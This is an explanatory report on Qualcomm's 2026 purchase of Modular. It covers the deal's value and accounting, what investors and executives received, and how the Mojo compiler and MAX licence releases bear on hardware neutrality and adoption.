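The first figure uses the closing price on 23 June. finanzen.at's *QUALCOMM Aktie* reports that the shares stood at $207.25 before trading began on 24 June, up 1.53 per cent, so they had closed at about $204.13 the day before. The second figure comes from Qualcomm's quarterly report, which valued Modular at approximately $3.1 billion using the share price on the day of completion.

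At the agreement: 19.2 million × $204 ≈ $3.92 billion

At completion: 18 million × $172 ≈ $3.1 billion

Deutscher called the first price Qualcomm's "last unaffected" close, meaning the last price before news of a deal could influence it, but Bloomberg's report had been public for a full day of trading by then. At the close on 22 June, before the report, 19.2 million shares were worth about $4.26 billion. The 8 per cent fall on 23 June lowered the deal's apparent price by about $340 million before Qualcomm had announced anything.

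Between the agreement and completion, the value of the deal fell by about $820 million. Two things changed, the share price and the number of shares, and their effects can be separated by changing one at a time:

Lower share price: 19.2 million × ($204 − $172) ≈ $610 million

Fewer shares: 1.2 million × $172 ≈ $210 million

The lower share price thus accounts for about three quarters of the fall. This figure is approximate because Qualcomm rounded both the number of shares and the total value. If it issued 17.8 million shares, which rounds to 18 million, the share price at completion would be about $174 and the lower share price would account for about 70 per cent of the fall. Qualcomm also wrote that it paid "primarily" in shares, so it may have paid a small part of the $3.1 billion in another form.

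In its note on the purchase, Qualcomm does not explain why it issued fewer shares than the maximum. Such limits often leave room for employees' unvested awards, which are shares that staff receive only if they stay, and for deductions such as the seller's costs. If the 1.2 million unissued shares were for such awards, Qualcomm's cost fell by less than the $820 million suggests, because it would still issue many of them later.

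### What Modular's investors received

When the companies agreed on the sale, it was worth about 2.4 times Modular's last private valuation of $1.6 billion, but by completion it was worth about 1.9 times that valuation. The later figure is the better measure of what the owners received, because they had no Qualcomm shares to sell until then.

The investors of 2025 put in $250 million, and their 16 per cent share of the $3.1 billion came to about $480 million. They nearly doubled their money in ten months, assuming that Modular issued few new shares in the meantime. The investors of 2023 put in $100 million. If the reported valuation of $600 million included that money, they bought about 17 per cent, which the 2025 round diluted to 14 per cent. That share was worth about $440 million at completion, or 4.4 times what they had paid.

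These estimates treat all of Modular's shares alike. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their money first if a company sells for little. In a sale at nearly twice the last valuation, they normally do better by splitting the proceeds with other shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so the assumption is probably close to the truth.

The gains were also still in Qualcomm shares. US securities law restricts the public sale of shares that a company has issued privately, so sellers commonly have the company register the shares with the regulator. Newsquawk's *Qualcomm (QCOM) selling stockholders may resell up to 17.8mln shares* describes such a registration as routine after a deal paid for in shares. Qualcomm's registration covers nearly all the shares it issued for Modular. It allows the holders to sell but does not require them to, and it does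 not show how many have sold.

Qualcomm also registered shares for resale after buying the processor start-up NuVia in 2021. Its *Prospectus* (2021) for that deal covered about 1.2 million shares, one fifteenth of the number it registered for Modular. The Modular shares are about 1.7 per cent of the 1,070 million Qualcomm shares outstanding on 2 November 2026, so they would be unlikely to move the share price much if the holders sold gradually.

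### Payments to employees and executives

WIRED's report *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* put the amount for employees at $300 million. Divided equally among about 150 people, that would be about $2 million each, though technology companies rarely divide such sums equally. WIRED did not report what conditions applied or whether the money was for shares employees already owned or for staying on after the sale.

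According to the quarterly report, Qualcomm issued 4 million of the 18 million shares to certain executives, whom the report does not name, on condition that they work for Qualcomm for four years. Qualcomm estimated that these shares were worth about $700 million, more than a fifth of the whole price. That is more than twice WIRED's figure of $300 million, so the two figures cannot cover exactly the same thing, but they could overlap if WIRED's included some of the executives' shares.

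Qualcomm will record part of the $700 million as the executives' pay and the rest as part of the purchase price. US accounting rules treat payment for future work as pay, even when the recipient is also a seller. If an executive must stay for four years to keep some shares, Qualcomm is also paying for work that he or she has not yet done. The purchase price is for the company as it stood on the day of completion, including the work its people had already done.

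Suppose an executive receives shares worth $100 million and the accountants attribute $60 million to ownership and work before the sale. Qualcomm adds the $60 million to the purchase price. It records the other $40 million as an expense of $10 million a year for four years, which lowers its reported profit. If the executive leaves early, Qualcomm stops recording the expense for any shares he or she loses.

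When Qualcomm bought Alphawave, for example, Alphawave's executives received shares worth $746 million. Qualcomm counted $453 million of this towards the purchase price and the remaining $293 million, or 39 per cent, as pay over four years.

If Qualcomm used the same proportions for Modular, about $275 million of the $700 million would count as pay, and the purchase price for accounting purposes would be about $2.8 billion. The pay would add nearly $70 million a year to Qualcomm's expenses, which is small for a company that recorded $2.6 billion in share-based pay in nine months. Qualcomm leaves share-based pay out of the results of its individual businesses, so the data centre unit's profits won't reflect this part of the cost of buying Modular.

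### Technology, goodwill and the team

A buyer also has to divide the purchase price between identifiable assets, such as technology and customer contracts, and goodwill, which is the remainder. Qualcomm's quarterly report covered a period that ended a month before the Modular deal closed, and the company wrote that it was not yet practicable to give even a preliminary split. Accounting rules allow a buyer up to a year to finish the split.

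Qualcomm's other recent purchases show how widely the split can vary.

| Purchase | Price | Technology and other intangible assets | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphawave | $2.27 billion | $346 million (15% of the price) | $2.21 billion (97%) |
| Seven smaller businesses | $1.1 billion | $295 million (27%) | $737 million (67%) |

The percentages do not add up to 100 because the buyer also takes on other assets and debts. If Modular's split fell between these two cases, a $2.8 billion purchase price would include roughly $430 million to $750 million for technology and $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion for goodwill.

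The technology figure may well be towards the low end. Qualcomm valued Alphawave's technology by the income it expected from it, a common method. Modular gave away most of its software, and it is hard to forecast a large income from code that competitors can use for free. The software could still be very valuable to Qualcomm by helping it sell chips, but accountants would probably count much of that benefit as goodwill.

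A large goodwill figure would not prove that Qualcomm valued the team at that amount. Accounting rules do not let a buyer list a group of skilled employees as a separate asset, so their value is included in goodwill, along with the extra sales the buyer hopes for and any overpayment. Even for Alphawave, Qualcomm did not give a separate figure for the workforce.

Dividing the $3.1 billion by 150 employees gives about $21 million each, but this ignores the value of the software, customers and brand. The service condition is better evidence of how much Qualcomm wanted particular people, since it made about $700 million of shares conditional on their staying. The condition runs for four years, until July 2030, and the strength of the incentive depends on Qualcomm's share price.

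## After the sale: Mojo's open-source release and the question of neutrality

### A neutral layer owned by a chipmaker

In 2022 Lattner and Davis argued that AI software for every maker's chips had to come from a company with no hardware of its own to favour. Qualcomm, which has owned Modular since July 2026, sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's and AMD's. A business that adopts Mojo or MAX to avoid depending on one chipmaker now depends on Qualcomm for its software.

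Developers and analysts raised this problem as soon as the deal became public. In Constellation Research's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller said it was key that Modular keep working across platforms under an owner with its own inference product. In *Qualcomm to Acquire Modular*, a thread on Modular's forum, a user called monte recalled an old fear that Mojo would be a "rug-pull", in which a company attracts developers and then takes away what they rely on. The user trusted Lattner but wrote that Qualcomm answers to its investors and is not bound by his promises. According to Techzine's *Mojo programming language reaches version 1.0*, The Register also questioned the language's independence.

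Qualcomm could favour its own chips without breaking anything on other makers' chips. Fast kernels take experts time to write, and the owner decides which chips those experts work on. In 2025, for example, the attention kernel for AMD's MI355X was still slow two months after Modular's engineers had started on the chip. If Qualcomm assigned these engineers to its own chips first, AMD's customers would wait longer for improvements, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate or an ordinary backlog.

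Timing matters for the same reason. Qualcomm wants models to run fast on its accelerators from the day the chips go on sale. If support for a rival's chip came six months after that chip's launch, many buyers would already have chosen.

An owner can also use the licence to favour some hardware over others. Before the sale, companies could use MAX commercially for free on any number of CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, but on no more than eight accelerators from other makers, according to a reply in the forum thread *How much does it cost to use Modlar products?*. Modular set that limit while independent, and Qualcomm could have set a similar one to favour its own chips.

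Even if Qualcomm behaved well, AMD might not want to show an unreleased chip to a Qualcomm subsidiary, and without early access Modular's support for that chip would come late. Modular could keep such information from the rest of Qualcomm, but neither Qualcomm's announcement of the completed deal nor Modular's main August announcement mentions any such safeguard.

### The promises and the founders' new jobs

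In June, Qualcomm had described Modular's developer community as "vendor-neutral". When it completed the purchase, it promised to keep Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud as products and brands, to invest more in them, and to continue Modular's commitment to an open ecosystem. Modular said on its forum that this ecosystem would be "open to all hardware makers". Three weeks later, Modular made the most specific promise, to keep supporting and optimising for hardware that competes directly with Qualcomm's.

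Qualcomm could keep all these promises and still put its own chips first. It did not commit to equal speed, equal timing or a minimum number of engineers for other makers' chips, and it did not say how long the promises would last.

Lattner became Qualcomm's executive vice president of advanced AI software and platforms. Davis became a senior vice president and Modular's general manager. Davis therefore runs the business that is supposed to be neutral, while Lattner, who has the most influence over Mojo's design, also has to help Qualcomm's products succeed.

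In November, Modular's website still listed both founders among its leaders. It also listed Eric Johnson, the product lead since before Mojo's launch, and Mostafa Hagog, an engineering leader who once ran Nvidia teams working on the cuDNN and CUTLASS libraries. Some of Modular's executives must stay until 2030 to keep part of their shares, so early departures would have been surprising.

### What Mojo 1.0 guarantees

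Modular released Mojo 1.0 on 11 August 2026. A week later the company told developers that code they wrote today would not break "out from under you".

Modular's formal commitment is weaker. It wrote that changes during the 1.x series "should primarily be additive", meaning they should mostly add features and leave existing ones alone. But it kept the right to make breaking changes, and said it would handle them with care, as C++ and other mature languages do. In a shorter notice, *Mojo 🔥 1.0 is here!* (2026), it added that 1.0 "does not mean the language is finished".

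Library authors can therefore expect far fewer of the renamings that broke old Mojo code, but they have no guarantee against them. The commitment also covers only the language. A matrix kernel written for AMD's GPUs should still compile under version 1.5, but Modular has not promised that the compiler will make it as fast as the equivalent kernel on a Qualcomm chip.

### The compiler's release and the new MAX licence

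On 18 August, at its developer conference ModCon 2026 in San Francisco, Modular published the source code of the Mojo compiler and its tools under the Apache 2.0 licence with LLVM exceptions, the same terms as LLVM. The exceptions let developers sell programs compiled with Mojo without putting them under an open-source licence, as FOSS Force's *Modular’s Got Its ‘Mojo’ Working Fully Open Source* (2026) explains. The rest of the language was already open, since Modular had released parts of the standard library in 2024 and all of it in January 2026.

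The release is weak evidence of Qualcomm's intentions, because Modular had promised it in December 2025. ABI Research (2026) pointed out that the plan was older than the deal, and Peddie (2026), in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA*, wrote that Qualcomm had bought a company already following this strategy. Going ahead was the minimum Qualcomm had to do, because cancelling the release would have confirmed the worst fears about the sale.

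Qualcomm's ownership may have had more influence on the terms for MAX, which Modular rewrote after the sale. At ModCon, Modular dropped the device limits. In June, a forum user named Kausch had pointed out in the thread *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?* that the old tiers would become "weird" once MAX ran on Qualcomm's chips, since a company could have used hundreds of Nvidia's GPUs for free but only eight of Qualcomm's accelerators. By ending Nvidia's advantage, the change helped Qualcomm, but it helped AMD and every other maker just as much.

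On 22 October Modular published the parts of MAX that it had kept closed. Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* lists the graph compiler, the runtime and the hardware back ends. When Modular introduced the back ends, it mentioned those for CPUs and GPUs, but not those for Qualcomm's, Google's or Amazon's accelerators.

| Software | Published | Licence | May outsiders publish and run their own version? |
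|---|---|---|---|
| Mojo standard library | 2024 to January 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| MAX kernels, model code and serving software | Mostly 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Mojo compiler and tools | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| MAX graph compiler, runtime and back ends | October 2026 | MAX License | Only in compiled form, except to contribute to Modular's version |

The last group is source-available, not open source. Under Modular's *MAX & Mojo Community License*, anyone can read and change the code and build commercial products on it without paying. But they may publish changed source code only in a copy meant for contributing to a Modular project. Otherwise, they may distribute their changed versions only as compiled programs, which are hard to read or modify.

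Modular gave fragmentation as its reason, writing that its goal of one programming model for all hardware would become much harder to reach if every platform developed its own incompatible version of MAX. Lattner had seen this happen to MLIR. The danger is real, but a rule that prevents incompatible versions also prevents a fully independent one, which users would want if Qualcomm neglected the original.

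Some of the other conditions also bear on neutrality:

- Nobody may feed MAX to an AI system in order to produce a replacement for it. Developers may use AI to read, analyse and improve the code.
- Companies that sell hosted AI services running on MAX must display a "Modular Accelerated" mark and get Modular's written approval for materials that carry it. This is looser than the old licence, which did not allow such services, but it gives Modular some control over cloud companies that compete with its own.
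- Modular and its affiliates may use data about how people use MAX for any purpose. A parent company normally counts as an affiliate, so a rival chipmaker testing a new product with MAX has reason to check what the software sends. Now that the source code is public, it can.
- Modular can change the terms for later releases, but users may keep the version they have under the terms that came with it.

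### What an open licence protects

If Qualcomm stopped supporting AMD's GPUs in Mojo, AMD could take the last version of the compiler, improve the part that produces code for its chips, and publish the modified copy, called a fork, without Qualcomm's permission. AMD would probably have to rename it, because the Apache licence grants no right to use the owner's trademarks, but Mojo programs would still compile.

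AMD could do the same with MAX's kernels and serving software, though it would have more trouble with the graph compiler and the runtime. It could repair them and give customers the compiled version, but it could not publish the repaired source code as the start of an independent project. A cloud company that wanted to build on AMD's repairs could not see them and would have to make its own. If AMD decided to replace these parts, it could not have an AI agent write a substitute from MAX's code.

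Patents also worried monte, because Qualcomm earns a large part of its profit from them. Mojo's Apache licence includes a patent grant. The MAX licence has one too, but it covers MAX "as delivered to You by Modular". A chipmaker that adds its own back end may therefore have weaker protection for the changed version than for the original.

The open-source licence allows others to fork Mojo, but they would need engineers who know the compiler. Although nearly 200 people have contributed more than 1,100 sets of changes to Mojo since the standard library opened, outsiders could not read the compiler's code before August 2026. Almost everyone who knows it well works for Qualcomm or used to work for Modular. Anyone who forked Mojo would have to hire some of these people or spend months learning the code, and the fork would fall behind if Qualcomm's team kept improving the original.

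LLVM is safer in this respect because many companies employ people who work on it. If one withdrew, the others would still have a capable team. On its website, Modular describes its planned alliance of hardware makers as "LLVM, but for AI". So far, though, a single company employs Mojo's core team.

### Who decides what goes into Mojo

Modular openly wants tight control over Mojo's design. In *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* (2026), it wrote that small design teams, "not committees", are best at finding the "soul" of a language, although they need feedback from a wider community. Outsiders can write proposals for new features, and Modular publishes some of its own. But its August announcements describe no formal process for deciding on them, such as the numbered proposals that Python's developers debate in public. Qualcomm's employees will decide whether to accept a proposal that would help AMD's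 chips but complicate the compiler for Qualcomm's.

At first, Modular did not accept outside contributions to the compiler. It wanted to be careful about contributions at a time when many people write code with AI, and aimed to accept changes to the compiler and tools by the end of 2026. It seems to have moved faster, since Plushcap lists a 17 September post about version 26.6 whose title begins "Open compiler contributions". Modular began accepting contributions to MAX in October, starting with bug fixes.

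In June, monte had proposed that an independent foundation take charge of Mojo. Python has one, and React and PyTorch, which both began at Meta, have moved to neutral foundations. Another user, Yordan, replied that a language needs money and strong partners, which Qualcomm could provide, and cited Swift as a successful project backed by a large company. monte answered that Apple's control had limited Swift's use elsewhere, and that Apple and Meta are mainly software companies, while Qualcomm makes chips.

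The comparison with Swift supports both of them, since Apple has paid for the language for more than a decade and most people still associate it with Apple's devices. A foundation would give Mojo a neutral owner for its name and judge of disputes, but it would not change who pays the engineers. If nearly all of them worked for Qualcomm, the foundation would find it hard to overrule the company.

Peddie wondered why Qualcomm had not handed Mojo to the Khronos Group, the standards body that manages OpenCL. Lattner had given a likely answer a year earlier, when he blamed OpenCL's failure in AI partly on its committee of competing chipmakers. Intel, Google and others are trying again to develop a shared standard with oneAPI, which the UXL Foundation runs. NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) concluded that Modular can move faster than such a group but depends on Qualcomm's investment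 and neutrality.

The alliance programme is Modular's attempt at a compromise, meant to give hardware makers, model developers and cloud companies a direct role in adapting MAX to their products and to let them help shape its future. In August, Modular was still "working toward" the programme and did not specify whether members would get a vote or could overrule Qualcomm on anything. In October, it promised to launch the programme within the next few months.

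### Which chips run now and which come later

At ModCon, Modular announced support for Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and two lines of Qualcomm accelerators, the custom chips on which it had yet to prove its design. It wrote in the same announcement that it would bring them into production over the coming months, so customers could not yet rely on them for live services.

| Hardware | Status as of the latest announcement |
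|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Serving live traffic on Modular Cloud (August) |
| Amazon Trainium and Google TPUs | Running on Modular's platform, production use planned (August) |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Running on Modular's platform, production use planned (August) |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly AI200 | Listed as supported, but integration still under way (August) |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon chips | Work begun (September) |

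The Cloud AI 100 is Qualcomm's older data-centre card, while the company's sales plans depend on the AI200 and its successors. Plushcap's summary of a Modular post about this work describes Qualcomm's accelerators as "being integrated", beginning with the Cloud AI 100 and extending to the AI200.

The ModCon announcement gives no speeds for any of the new chips. In it, Modular claims that adding each chip took less than a tenth of the engineering work that new AI hardware traditionally requires. Modular did not publish the hours or define the traditional amount, so nobody can check the number.

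The TPU offers better evidence. Engineers from HTEC, an engineering firm, added support for it, and Modular's staff only assisted. Modular said the work took a few people a few months. TPUs differ so much from GPUs that they were one of the hardest tests of the design. If HTEC's kernels prove fast, they will be the strongest evidence so far for Modular's claim that supporting a new chip takes little work. The port also matters for neutrality, because a chipmaker that can hire outside engineers to add support has less reason to worry about Qualcomm's priorities.

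Qualcomm's own chips have featured prominently. On 23 September Lattner appeared at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii. Ahn Se-jun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that Qualcomm had begun extending Modular's software to Snapdragon PCs and other devices. Lattner said the software supported chips from six major makers and that developers should be free to choose the best hardware for each use.

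Work on rival chips has also continued. In late October, the unfinished release notes for MAX 26.8 included support for a language model stored in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that Nvidia developed for its own GPUs (*MAX nightly*, 2026). One entry cannot show how Modular divides its engineers' time. Outsiders could find out by measuring how long MAX takes to reach full speed on each new chip from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm.

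### Reasons for Qualcomm to support its rivals

Peddie argued that neutrality is in Qualcomm's interest. Qualcomm can't sell its chips to developers who write only for CUDA, while software that runs on any chip makes chipmakers compete on speed, power use and cost. Giving away the compiler also cost Qualcomm little, because it was never going to earn much from licensing it.

This argument is strongest for Nvidia's GPUs. Most potential customers own them and will adopt MAX only if it runs well on the machines they have. Qualcomm has less reason to help AMD or a start-up with a new accelerator, because they compete with it for customers considering leaving Nvidia. Qualcomm's interest in openness could also fade if its accelerators sold well, because MAX would make it easier for Qualcomm's own customers to switch to other hardware.

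For now, Modular Cloud gives Qualcomm a more immediate reason to keep supporting Nvidia and AMD GPUs well. The service runs on those chips, so slower kernels would raise Modular's own costs. That could change once Qualcomm's accelerators are added to the service and Modular has to decide which chips handle each customer's traffic.

AMD has been willing to cooperate. It appeared on stage at ModCon, which ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026) called "a big step". But speaking at a conference requires little commitment, and AMD has free software of its own that it could use instead. Giving Modular early access to its next GPU would be a much better sign of trust.

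### Adoption by the end of 2026

Modular's largest named customer after the sale was MiniMax, an AI company that runs its M3 model on a dedicated part of Modular Cloud. Modular wrote new kernels for M3, which uses an unusual form of attention to handle inputs of up to a million tokens. Modular described both MiniMax's traffic and that of its whole platform as "billions of tokens per minute", so MiniMax may account for much of the platform's volume.

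Before opening the service to everyone in August, Modular had also run models for some months as ModelRun on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different providers. Modular said its endpoints often ranked at or near the top for speed there. NAND Research still considered Modular's record in live use limited beyond a few showcase customers.

Other companies offered less binding support. Microsoft is working with Modular to bring Mojo to Windows without the Linux layer it has needed. d-Matrix, a start-up that makes accelerator chips, praised a shared commitment to open standards, but Modular did not announce support for those chips.

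Programmers were divided in a discussion on the forum Hacker News. One had waited for the open compiler before trying Mojo and was enjoying it. Others thought that years of secrecy had wasted the early enthusiasm, and one doubted that Mojo would ever catch on. Another suspected that Qualcomm would abandon the language and keep only the cloud business. Someone replied that the open-source plan had existed long before Qualcomm was involved. A developer who had considered moving a medical-imaging library from Rust found that Mojo 1.0 was not ready for the job.

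Modular kept up its pace of releases during the autumn, with Mojo 1.1 coming out on 17 September. Mojo's website now marks the first phase of the roadmap as complete and the second, on general systems programming, as in progress. In October the company started a grant programme for its community. It also invited questions about the MAX licence and scheduled a live session on the subject for 10 November. The announcements seem to have drawn a small audience on the company's forum. By mid-November, Modular's thread announcing that MAX's source was available had 173 views, and the one for Mojo 1.0 had about 1,200. Many more people probably read the news on the company's blog or elsewhere, but few came to the forum to discuss it.
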